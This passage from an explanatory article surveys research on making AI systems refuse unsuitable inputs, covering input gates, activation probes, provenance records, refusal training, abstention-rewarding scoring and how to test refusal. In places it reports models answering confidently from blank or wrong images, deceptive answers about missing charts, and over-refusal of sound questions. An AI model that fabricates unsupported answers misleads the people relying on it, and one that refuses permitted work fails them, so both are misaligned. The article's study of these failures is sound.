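Face image quality scores serve a different purpose. They can warn that a face is blurred, dark or turned away, but in the New York pharmacy case, a filter that relied on them would probably have rejected the pixelated still, the only picture of the suspect, and accepted the clear photograph of Woody Harrelson.

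For vision-language models, the gate has to compare the image with the question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, first look for blank images, using simple statistics such as how much the brightness varies. They then use CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, to compare each small patch of the picture with the question. At each layer of CLIP's image network, they average the similarity of the ten best-matching patches. If the picture is relevant, this average should rise in the later layers as the network represents more of the picture's content. The alignment score is

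0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late-layer average + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

where the final similarity compares the whole image with the question, the gain is the difference between the late-layer and early-layer averages, and the slope is the trend across all layers.

They tested the gate on 19,004 cases from ten collections of questions about X-rays, scanned documents, videos and other material. A quarter of the cases had the right image, a quarter a different image from the same collection, a quarter an image from another collection, and a quarter a black rectangle. Without a gate, the 14 models answered despite having the wrong image in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases. The maximum possible was 75%, because the other quarter had the right image.

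The alignment check reduced this to 7.5% of all cases, which was one in ten of the unsuitable images. Adding the model's judgement of whether the image fitted the question, and training a classifier to combine the signals, lowered it to 5.9–7.2%. The model's judgement was unreliable on its own. When prompted to make this judgement, Qwen2.5-VL-72B still let through 9.9% and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 59.6%.

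The average combines very different results for different kinds of input. The gate caught nearly all the black rectangles, so it must have let through about 15% of the real but unrelated pictures. It also rejected many good inputs. The alignment check sorted 83.5% of cases correctly into related, unrelated and blank, so it may have turned away as many as 36% of the questions that came with the right image. The best combined version may have turned away up to 21%.

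On one collection of chest X-ray questions, the alignment score separated the right X-ray from another X-ray in the same collection with an AUROC of 0.497, which is no better than chance. This is unsurprising because a question such as whether the lungs are clear can be asked about anyone's chest X-ray. The other X-ray is unsuitable only because it shows the wrong patient, and the question doesn't identify the patient.

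### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations. *Mirage Probes* describes probes that look for signs that a vision-language model is answering without relying on the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues ran two open models on the same questions with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model had said it could not answer without the image.

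To stop the probes from learning to recognise topics, they rephrased each question four times and paired rephrasings of the same question that had received different labels. Simple probes trained on these pairs used the main stream of activity that passes between layers to identify the label with up to 75% accuracy in one model and 72% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference in activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 97.4% and 96.0% on a set of radiology questions.

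Those last figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers created the labels by comparing answers with and without the image, and the best probes compare the same two runs. The labels are also uncertain, since an image that confirms what the text suggested can leave the model's answer unchanged. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

Probes can still beat an outside gate. Miah and colleagues fitted one to Qwen2.5-VL-7B that separated related from unrelated images with an AUROC of 0.903, against 0.825 for their alignment score on the same cases. The probe's AUROC depended on the layer it read, falling to 0.813 at one other layer. Probes also require access to the model's internal activations, which companies do not usually give to customers, and developers have to train a new probe for each model. Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes read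 the activations after the model has written its answer, so they could be used to withhold an answer but not to avoid the computation needed to generate it.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only that the model used the picture, so a model that based its answer on the wrong patient's X-ray would still pass.

### Where did the picture come from?

The photograph of Woody Harrelson was irrelevant in the search for the pharmacy thief, but it would be a proper input for a search for Harrelson. A detector that receives only the file must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, however good its features or training data.

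A detector can also miss a realistic face generated from a sketch, unless it finds traces of the image generator. The software therefore needs a provenance record, an account of where the file came from and what people have done to it.

A camera or editing program that supports Content Credentials, an industry standard, attaches a cryptographically signed note to the file describing how it made or changed the picture. The signature makes later tampering with the note detectable, but a screenshot of the picture won't include the note. A missing note therefore proves little, and a system that refused every file without one would probably refuse a lot of genuine surveillance footage.

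A valid signed record can also be irrelevant if it doesn't connect the picture to the event under investigation. The officer in the Dillon case photographed a computer screen, so at best a signed record would have shown that the officer's device took an authentic photograph that day. The table applies this requirement to the pharmacy case and adds an imaginary witness sketch.

| Picture | Familiarity and quality checks | Record of how the file was made | Record of its link to the theft |
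|---|---|---|---|
| Original still | May fail because of the blur | Surveillance camera | Right place and time |
| Photograph of Harrelson | Likely to pass | Genuine photograph | None |
| Scan of a witness sketch | May fail | Scanned drawing | Through the witness's memory |
| Realistic face made from the sketch | Likely to pass | Image generator, if the record survives | Through the witness's memory, with invented detail |

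A face search system could require a case number, the original file and a record of where the picture came from. Software could then have stopped the Harrelson search, because the photograph came from the internet and not the pharmacy's camera. Such a rule would catch careless substitutions but not deliberately false entries. This argument for recording provenance is based on how such records work, not on a trial in a police department.

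Hospitals are better placed to use provenance because they already give each patient a number. Software can compare the number in an X-ray file with the one on the doctor's request and stop if they differ. This check catches a mismatch that the alignment score could detect no better than chance. It would miss an X-ray that a technician had filed under the wrong patient's number, because the two numbers would match.

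## How can a model be trained to refuse?

An input gate leaves the main model unchanged, but developers can also train the model itself to withhold an answer. For a classifier, the simplest method is to add a label for "none of these". The developers of the skin classifier for hives, shingles and cellulitis could collect photos of other rashes, label them "other" and train the classifier as before. Suppose a photo of a drug rash still gets scores of 3, 1 and 0 for the three diseases but now gets 4 for "other". The softmax function gives "other" a probability of 70%, and the probability of hives falls from 84% to 26%.

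Outlier exposure keeps the original labels and teaches the classifier to be unsure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added sample foreign inputs to the training data and penalised the classifier for favouring any label on them:

loss = average of −ln p_y(x) over ordinary inputs + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k(x′) over foreign examples

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label for an ordinary input x, x′ is a foreign example, the sum runs over all K labels, and λ is the weight given to the foreign examples (0.5 for images). If the model assigns a drug rash probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% for the three diseases, the foreign term is about 1.84. The term is smallest, at ln 3 or about 1.10, when each disease gets a probability of one third. A confidence of 33% would fall below any sensible threshold, so the system could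 refuse.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on foreign images from collections they had not used in training. With a classifier that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of foreign images also rejected 62.7% of ordinary ones. Outlier exposure reduced that to 38.5%. With a ten-class classifier, it reduced the figure from 34.9% to 9.5%.

In both methods, the foreign examples cover only the kinds of input that somebody thought of, a weakness Li and colleagues found when they used cups and skyscrapers as "other". Varied examples help. For instance, a classifier for house numbers that had natural photographs as its foreign examples could also recognise emojis as foreign. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. Random photographs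 from the web might teach the skin classifier to be unsure about cars, but probably not about drug rashes that resemble hives.

### One question, four images

A vision-language model can refuse in a sentence, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to, because the training data contain no blank or wrong images. TIDE, a method by Ahmed and colleagues, adds such images. It pairs each of 3,000 questions about material such as X-rays, documents and street scenes with four different images.

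One training question asks what type of drink a picture shows. The valid image contains bottles of beer, so the correct answer is "beer". The model also receives the question with a blank image, with a wrong image of the same kind (perhaps a street scene without drinks) and with a wrong image of another kind (perhaps an X-ray). It learns to respond to the blank image with "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank", and to the two wrong images by saying that the picture does not show what the question asks about.

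Training has two stages. Stage 1 adjusts only the projector, the component that converts the image into a form the language model can process. It compares the question with five candidates: the valid image, the two wrong images, and the valid images of two other questions. If s₀ is the cosine similarity between the question and its valid image, and s₁ to s₄ are the similarities for the others, the loss is

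stage 1 loss = −ln { exp(s₀/0.2) / [exp(s₀/0.2) + exp(s₁/0.2) + … + exp(s₄/0.2)] }

Suppose the valid image has a similarity of 0.6 and each of the other four has 0.2. The fraction is then 65% and the loss is 0.43. If all five had the same similarity, the loss would be ln 5, or 1.61, so minimizing the loss trains the projector to distinguish the valid image from the others.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that if images carry some information about the answers, a model that ignores images cannot minimise the combination of the ordinary loss and a contrast like this one. But their proof covers a different score, which measures how much more probable the correct answer is with the image than with a blank. When they trained with that score, mirages stayed near their original rate. The term for the blank is the same for all five candidates and cancels out, so training never changes how the model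 responds to a blank.

Stage 2 supplies the missing lesson. It freezes the projector and trains a small set of extra weights in the language model, using all four versions of each question:

stage 2 loss = ¼ × average of [−ln p(A | Q, valid) − ln p(D₁ | Q, blank) − ln p(D₂ | Q, same kind) − ln p(D₂ | Q, other kind)]

A is the correct answer to question Q, D₁ is the refusal for blank images and D₂ is the refusal for wrong images. With these targets, a model that ignores the image has a high loss. It would have to respond the same way to all four versions, so the best it could do is give A and D₁ a probability of one quarter each and D₂ one half. Its loss would be at least 1.04, even if it could work out A from the question alone. In the earlier fracture example, where 95% of the answers were yes, ignoring the image raised the loss by only 0.20.

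### Fewer mirages, more false refusals

Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to ten base models and trained some of them more than once, for 15 configurations in all. They tested these on 1,000 new questions, again with four images each. Training reduced the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The table gives the averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

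| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage on a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage on a wrong image of another kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage on a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False refusal of a valid image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one remained the hardest to reject in all 15 configurations. A model can reject a blank image without considering the question, but to reject the wrong street scene it has to check the image against the question.

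The rate of false refusals was unpredictable. The four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, yet their false refusal rates ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. The runs with the fewest mirages refused the most valid images. One run of InternVL3-8B cut mirages to 2.9% but refused 44.3% of valid images.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users send unsuitable images. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests and 2% come with a wrong image of the same kind. Based on the averages in the table, training would prevent two or three mirages and add about 120 false refusals. If the 2% were blank images instead, training would prevent about 15 mirages and still add about 120 false refusals, but software can detect blank images without any training.

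After training, developers can shift the balance between false refusals and mirages by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, this reduced false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

A gate can let through as few mirages as the trained model. Ahmed and colleagues put one in front of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using SigLIP, a model that scores how well images and text fit together. Both allowed 6.0% mirages, and the gate refused slightly fewer valid images, 25.8%. The trained model answered more questions about valid images correctly, 45.4% against 38.4%, because a gate can't improve answers as training can. An instruction to decline unsupported questions left 7.0% mirages but caused 38.0% false refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest initial mirage rate of the ten models, and the gate compared less well on most of the others.

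The training also carried over to new material. On MMStar, a separate benchmark of questions about images, mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% while accuracy stayed about the same. Ahmed and colleagues selected the wrong images for MMStar by a different procedure, but these were still blanks, images of the same kind and images of another kind. In an experiment using only stage 2, they left each of the ten subject areas out of training in turn, and the mirage rate in the missing area averaged 9.0%. The refusals therefore extended to unfamiliar subjects, but there is less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of mismatch. In one test, blurring the valid images raised refusals from 29.2% to 63.0%, although blur was not among the kinds of unsuitable input in training.

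### Which examples made the difference?

To find out what caused the improvement, Ahmed and colleagues repeated stage 2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples. The original model had a mirage rate of 44.7% on these test questions and refused 1.6% of valid images.

| Examples added to the valid ones | Mirages | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong images of another kind | 41.1% | 2.8% |
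| Wrong images of the same kind | 30.9% | 10.8% |
| Both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| Both kinds of wrong image, and blanks | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Random wrong images, and blanks | 5.8% | 24.0% |
| Unanswerable questions about valid images | 77.3% | 0.4% |

To refuse an unsuitable image, the model apparently needs training examples that pair unsuitable images with refusals. In the last row, the model learned the same refusal sentence, but only for questions that no picture could answer, and it produced more mirages than before. Two more training runs gave similar results. An older set of training examples, which teaches models to reject false statements about valid images, also left mirages high, at 73.9%.

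Random wrong images worked as well as the carefully selected ones, but lowered accuracy on valid images by about three percentage points. Using random images would make the method easier to apply, since developers could shuffle images they already have.

It is less clear whether stage 1 helps. On the same questions, both stages together produced 6.0% mirages, about the same as stage 2 alone, and 29.2% false refusals, which was higher than with stage 2 alone. Ahmed and colleagues did not test stage 2 alone on the other base models, so the effect of adding stage 1 there is unknown.

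The order of the stages can matter a great deal. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B went through stage 1 after stage 2, it lost most of its refusals of wrong images and its overall mirage rate rose above 50%, although some other models did better with this order. Later training can therefore undo a model's refusals, so a hospital that adapts such a model to its own records would need to test it again.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

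Training a model on written refusals requires someone to decide in advance which inputs it should decline. Another approach is to score the model's answers so that declining is sometimes the best choice.

Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a guess can then never do worse than declining, so developers who optimise for these scores encourage guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

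p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Declining scores 0, so answering is better exactly when p is above t. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the scores are as follows.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | Decline |

This is Chow's rule in another form. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the deduction is 19 points and the confidence threshold is 95%.

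The scoring rule can change which version of a model looks better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline whenever its two answers disagreed. This lowered its average score from 0.49 to 0.42 when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost one point.

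Telling a model when to decline is not enough to make it follow the rule. GPT-5 and three other leading models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of smaller open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

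Developers can train a model to refuse by deducting points for wrong answers but not for refusals. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring responses more likely. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with λ = 0 got about 15% wrong. When trained with λ between 1 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

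On competition mathematics, setting λ to 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and left about 88% of answers correct. Raising λ to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then declined 34% of the problems.

A deduction that is too large can teach a model to decline every question, as happened on the logic puzzles with λ = 20. *KARL* (2026) explains how even a deduction of 1 can have this effect. Training often generates several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven responses are wrong and the eighth is "I don't know", which scores 0, the average is −0.875 and training reinforces declining. Such groups are common early in training, so the model may stop attempting questions before it has learned to solve them.

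Learned refusals can also be fragile. Moon trained a model to decline questions according to a threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words".

These experiments used questions that a model might get wrong, most of which had a correct answer. When the input is unsuitable, the scoring rule can reward guessing. If the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is yes for 95% of X-rays, a model that guesses yes from a blank image will be marked correct 95% of the time. Even with 9 points off for each mistake, guessing scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 on average, so the rule rewards a mirage. To prevent this, developers would have to mark every diagnosis from a blank image as wrong, whatever the patient's condition. Ahmed and colleagues do the equivalent by basing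 their training targets on whether the image supports the question, not on how likely a guess is to be right.

### Signs of a problem that do not reach the answer

Some models carry information that a question is defective but answer it anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The researchers prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, and the models did so for between 17% and 54% of the problems, depending on the model.

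Liu and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal activity to separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right over 80% of the time by the end.

The paper's title suggests that the models knowingly give wrong answers, which is more than this evidence shows. A probe can find information that the model never uses in choosing its answer. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models and asked them to explain why the problem was unsolvable, and many explained it correctly. But the request itself revealed that the problem was unsolvable, so the models may have found the flaw only then.

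Liu and colleagues monitored the signal during reasoning and intervened to encourage a refusal when it indicated that the problem was unsolvable. For the model that had refused least often, correct refusals rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell only from 62% to 61%.

Changing the prompt can make a model refuse more often, without training or access to the model's internal activity. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered up the lesion in 200 skin photographs and asked MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, for a diagnosis. It declined 12% of the time and otherwise tended to name basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked it to describe the lesion's visible features before deciding, it declined 72% of the time.

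The same prompt improved the model's diagnoses of uncovered lesions, so the refusals did not come only from a general reluctance to answer. Wang and colleagues found that it increased the model's attention to the image by 30–40%. This is consistent with better use of the image, but it does not prove that the model's answers depended on what the image showed. Even with the prompt, the model diagnosed 56 lesions that were hidden in the image.

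### What would carry over to a face matcher?

A face matcher ranks candidates and doesn't produce text, so it can't be trained to write a refusal or to describe a picture before deciding. Its developers could still adapt some of the methods above, though none of the experiments used a face matcher.

The scoring rule is the easiest to adapt, because developers can use it to set the search threshold without retraining the matcher. In the earlier example of a search through a million strangers, 31% of the returned names were right. With one point for a right name and one point off for a wrong one, each name would score 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38 on average, so the search should return nothing unless a stricter threshold raises the average above zero. For sketches, developers would have to measure the error rates by testing the matcher on sketches.

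Developers could use outlier exposure to train a face matcher to give drawings and heavily edited faces low similarity scores with everyone. This would help only in searches that discard matches below a threshold score. Developers would also have to decide whether the matcher should identify people from drawings or reject drawings, since they can't train it to do both.

A separate gate avoids this conflict. Ahmed and colleagues tested a simple classifier that accepts or rejects an image using the similarity scores from stage 1, without needing a written answer. Across the 15 configurations, it reduced mirage rates to between 14.8% and 44.5%, which is worse than the full method but well below the original rates. A face search company could train a gate on ordinary photographs, sketches, composites, pasted features and generated faces. Judging by the ablations, the training set should include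 examples of each, because training on one kind of unsuitable image does not reliably transfer to another.

The lookalike's photo is equivalent to a wrong image of the same kind. That was the hardest case even for models that could compare the image with a written question. A gate for face searches would need something else to compare the photo with, such as the original camera still.

The software could then refuse a replacement photo unless it matched the still. In the pharmacy case, the still was so pixelated that it would probably have matched no photo, not even the suspect's own passport photo, so the software would have refused Woody Harrelson's portrait along with every other replacement. That seems right, because the detectives had no better evidence than the still that any replacement looked like the suspect.

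## How should refusal be tested?

A test of refusal has to count both the unsuitable inputs that a system answers and the usable ones that it refuses. A gate that refused every picture would have stopped the search with Woody Harrelson's portrait, but it would have been useless. Miah and colleagues point out that a detector can bring their own measure, the mirage rate, close to zero by refusing everything.

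### What the common measures leave out

AUROC compares a detector's scores for random pairs of inputs, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a deployed gate needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't indicate how well the gate will work at the one chosen.

For example, detector A might give 90% of unsuitable inputs a lower score than any ordinary input, but score the other 10% no differently from ordinary ones. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detector B's scores for ordinary and unsuitable inputs might follow two bell curves of equal width whose averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is also 0.95.

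| Unsuitable inputs caught | Ordinary inputs that A rejects | Ordinary inputs that B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 95% | 50% | 25% |

The second row gives each detector's false alarms at 95% detection, another common measure. It favours B, although A is much better for a developer who would settle for catching 90%. Papers also differ in which rate they fix at 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the share of foreign images caught, while CORE's developers fixed the share of ordinary images accepted. To set a threshold that catches 95% of unsuitable inputs, a developer needs samples of them, and the figure may not hold for other kinds.

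Risk and coverage describe the whole system instead of the detector. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The classifier for hives, shingles and cellulitis made four errors on its 100 test images, and withholding its less confident answers would have had these effects:

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
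|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 94% | 2 | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 88% | 1 | 1.1% |

These figures look good partly because every test image showed one of the three diseases. If the test had included 25 drug rashes and the classifier had answered 15 of them at the 0.80 threshold, the risk would have been 17/109, or 16%. Coverage also doesn't distinguish good refusals from bad ones. At the same threshold, four of the six withheld answers were correct.

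Tests should also measure false refusal, the share of usable inputs that a system turns away. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) measured how often eight models declined multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong answer in its place. ChatGPT Astra declined 63.0% of the questions that had a correct option, and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra declined none. Removing the correct option raised the refusal rate by only about 5 percentage points on average.

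Astra declined about 74% of the defective questions, but it also declined most of the sound ones, so a test that used only defective questions would have made it look the most careful. Some of its refusals of sound questions may have been reasonable, because a model should be able to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

Two systems are easier to compare if they have the same rate of false refusal. Ahmed and colleagues trained one model several times, and two of the runs differed by 8.1 percentage points in their mirage rates. When the researchers adjusted the runs to refuse the same number of valid images, the difference was at most 2.7 points, so most of the apparent improvement had come from refusing more often.

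Changing how a model is used can have a similar effect. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about long documents. In one setting, the model working alone got 66.2% of answerable questions and 52.8% of unanswerable ones right. A sequence of agents using the same model got 46.2% of the answerable questions and 90.7% of the unanswerable ones right.

### When most refusals are wrong

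Even an accurate gate can be wrong in most of its refusals. If 200 of 10,000 inputs are unsuitable, a gate that catches 95% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of the 9,800 usable inputs will make 190 correct refusals and 490 wrong ones. Only 28% of its refusals will be correct.

In general, if π is the share of unsuitable inputs, d the share of them that the gate catches and f the share of usable inputs that it rejects,

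share of refusals that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The same gate gives very different results as π changes:

| Unsuitable inputs | Right refusals per 10,000 inputs | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 500 | 2% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 75% | 7,125 | 125 | 98% |

The last row has the same mix of inputs as the test by Miah and colleagues. They divide the number of mirages by the number of all inputs, so the 7.5% mirage rate of their alignment check also depends on the mix. If only 2% of inputs were unsuitable, the same check would have a mirage rate of 0.2% without being any better.

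A gate can be worth having even if most of its refusals are wrong. In the 2% example, it reduces the number of unsuitable inputs that get an answer from 200 to 10. If the system answers every unsuitable input wrongly and every other input correctly, the gate prevents 190 wrong answers by making 680 refusals, so it is worth having when a wrong answer is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a refusal. But operators who find that seven in ten refusals are mistaken may stop taking them seriously.

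After launch, a company can estimate false refusals by having people check a sample of the rejected inputs. The unsuitable inputs that got through are much harder to find. In the 2% example, 10 of the 9,320 accepted inputs are unsuitable, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 0.5 of them on average. Testers therefore need to submit unsuitable inputs on purpose.

### What belongs in the test set

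A useful test set includes unsuitable inputs of several kinds, along with unusual ones that deserve an answer.

| Kind of input | Bone-age program | Face search |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the training data | Photo of a car | Photo of a car |
| Near the training data | X-ray of a shoulder | Pencil sketch |
| Irrelevant but ordinary-looking | Another child's hand X-ray | Clear portrait of a lookalike |
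| Unsuitable, and of a kind never used to train the gate | X-ray of two hands | Sketch redrawn by an image generator |
| Usable but unusual | Hand with a missing finger | Dim but recognisable camera still |

Without the last row, a gate could get a perfect score by rejecting anything odd. Testers should also report each row separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average mirage rate of 9.4%, but its rate on wrong images of the same kind was 24.4%.

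Ahmed and colleagues' test covers several of these kinds by pairing each question with the right image, a blank one and both types of wrong image. The question stays the same, so a model can't pass by learning which questions sound unanswerable.

To keep training material out of the test, the researchers also sorted 4,746 questions into 3,141 clusters, putting questions with the same image or identical wording together. They assigned whole clusters to training or testing before choosing the wrong images. They had already looked at 712 of the 1,000 test questions during earlier development, which could have influenced their design. On the 288 they had not seen, the training still reduced mirages in all 15 configurations, to between 2.0% and 12.0%.

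### Checking the judge

A test also needs a way to judge whether each response is a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge this from the question, the response, a caption of the image and a note of which kind of image it was. It counted a response to an unsuitable image as a mirage unless the response pointed out the problem or described what a wrong image showed. Another model wrote the captions, which could have introduced errors, but GPT-5.5 reached the same verdict on 97.9% of 12,000 responses when it was given the images themselves.

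Two people then labelled 420 responses without knowing which system had produced them or what GPT-5.5 had decided, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.5 had caught 95.7% of the responses that people called mirages, but people agreed with only 60.4% of the mirages it reported. The true number of mirages in the sample was therefore about 63% (0.604/0.957) of the number it counted. The error didn't change the order of the five configurations the researchers checked, so GPT-5.5 is more reliable as a judge for comparing systems than for estimating how often one fails.

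An older judge, which saw only the response, agreed with people less than GPT-5.5 did (0.468 versus 0.628, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The human labels were uncertain too. The two people disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images of the same kind, but on only 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

GPT-5.5 does not count a response as a mirage if the model accurately describes the wrong patient's X-ray. This rule is fair for scoring the model, which can't detect the mix-up, but the patient still gets somebody else's result. A hospital would need to change the rule and count these cases separately, as failures of the whole system.

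### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Guérin and colleagues want monitors to be judged by the errors they catch, and they tested what happens when researchers instead score monitors by the unfamiliar inputs they detect. They simulated a perfect detector that rejected every out-of-distribution image and accepted every ordinary one, then measured how many of an image classifier's errors it would have caught. They used 27 out-of-distribution datasets and tested two classifiers with each.

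When the out-of-distribution images showed unfamiliar classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. These were mistakes on ordinary images, which the detector accepted by design. It missed a larger share when the out-of-distribution images were altered versions of familiar ones, such as blurred or brightened photographs, and it also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

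The choice of score also affected which monitor looked best. Of the six real monitors compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most errors, but it had no such advantage when the monitors were scored on unfamiliar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the error-based score, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that use cameras to land aircraft.

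Counting errors is the better basis for most tests, but it can reward lucky guesses. A monitor scored only on errors gets credit for accepting a correct diagnosis that a model guessed from a blank image. Testers can avoid this by labelling whether each answer is right and whether the input supports it, then giving the monitor credit for accepting an answer only when both are true.

### High scores without the pictures

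Ordinary benchmarks lack the second label, and Asadi and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave four leading models the questions from six image benchmarks without the images and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Their average scores were between 70% and 80%. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. For every model on every benchmark, accuracy without the images was greater than the gain from adding them.

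The ratio somewhat exaggerates what the models can work out from the text, because it counts lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 60% with images and 45% without has a mirage score of 75%. But random guessing would get 25%, so without images the model keeps only 20 of its 35 points above chance, or 57%.

Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that the researchers could not always distinguish from human-written ones.

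The model never saw an X-ray. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, from a training set that the radiologists had not studied, so its result doesn't make it better than a radiologist at reading X-rays. A high score on this test is no evidence that a model uses the X-ray, or that it would notice if the X-ray were missing.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. For 46.1% of the questions in the ten collections that Ahmed and colleagues used, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without seeing the image. Asadi and colleagues call for private benchmarks without the clues that let models answer without the image. As an easier first step, developers could run every image benchmark a second time without images and publish both scores.

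### AbstentionBench and newer models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of refusal, and it uses text. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. In some mathematics and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

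The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama did hardly any better than the smallest.

Training two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, to reason made them worse at declining to answer than the models they were built from, by 24% on average. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but either left recall unchanged or lowered it. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers during training encourages models to sound certain.

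Reasoning models can do better at this, though. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5's reasoning version for admitting when it couldn't complete a task, including tasks with a missing image. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's recall on AbstentionBench was 53%, compared with 44% for the earlier o3. On questions about charts with the images removed, it gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3.

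The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports that GPT-5.2's failure rate on a missing-image test was 88.8% with strict instructions about the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% with looser ones. GPT-5.1 had scored about 34% in both conditions. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to the strict instructions, but they can't explain the rise from 34% to 54% under the looser ones. Developers should repeat refusal tests for each new version, using the kinds of prompts their customers use.

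In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three later models on one dataset from each of AbstentionBench's six categories. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

| Why the question has no definite answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Intention unclear | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
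| Model's knowledge out of date | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |
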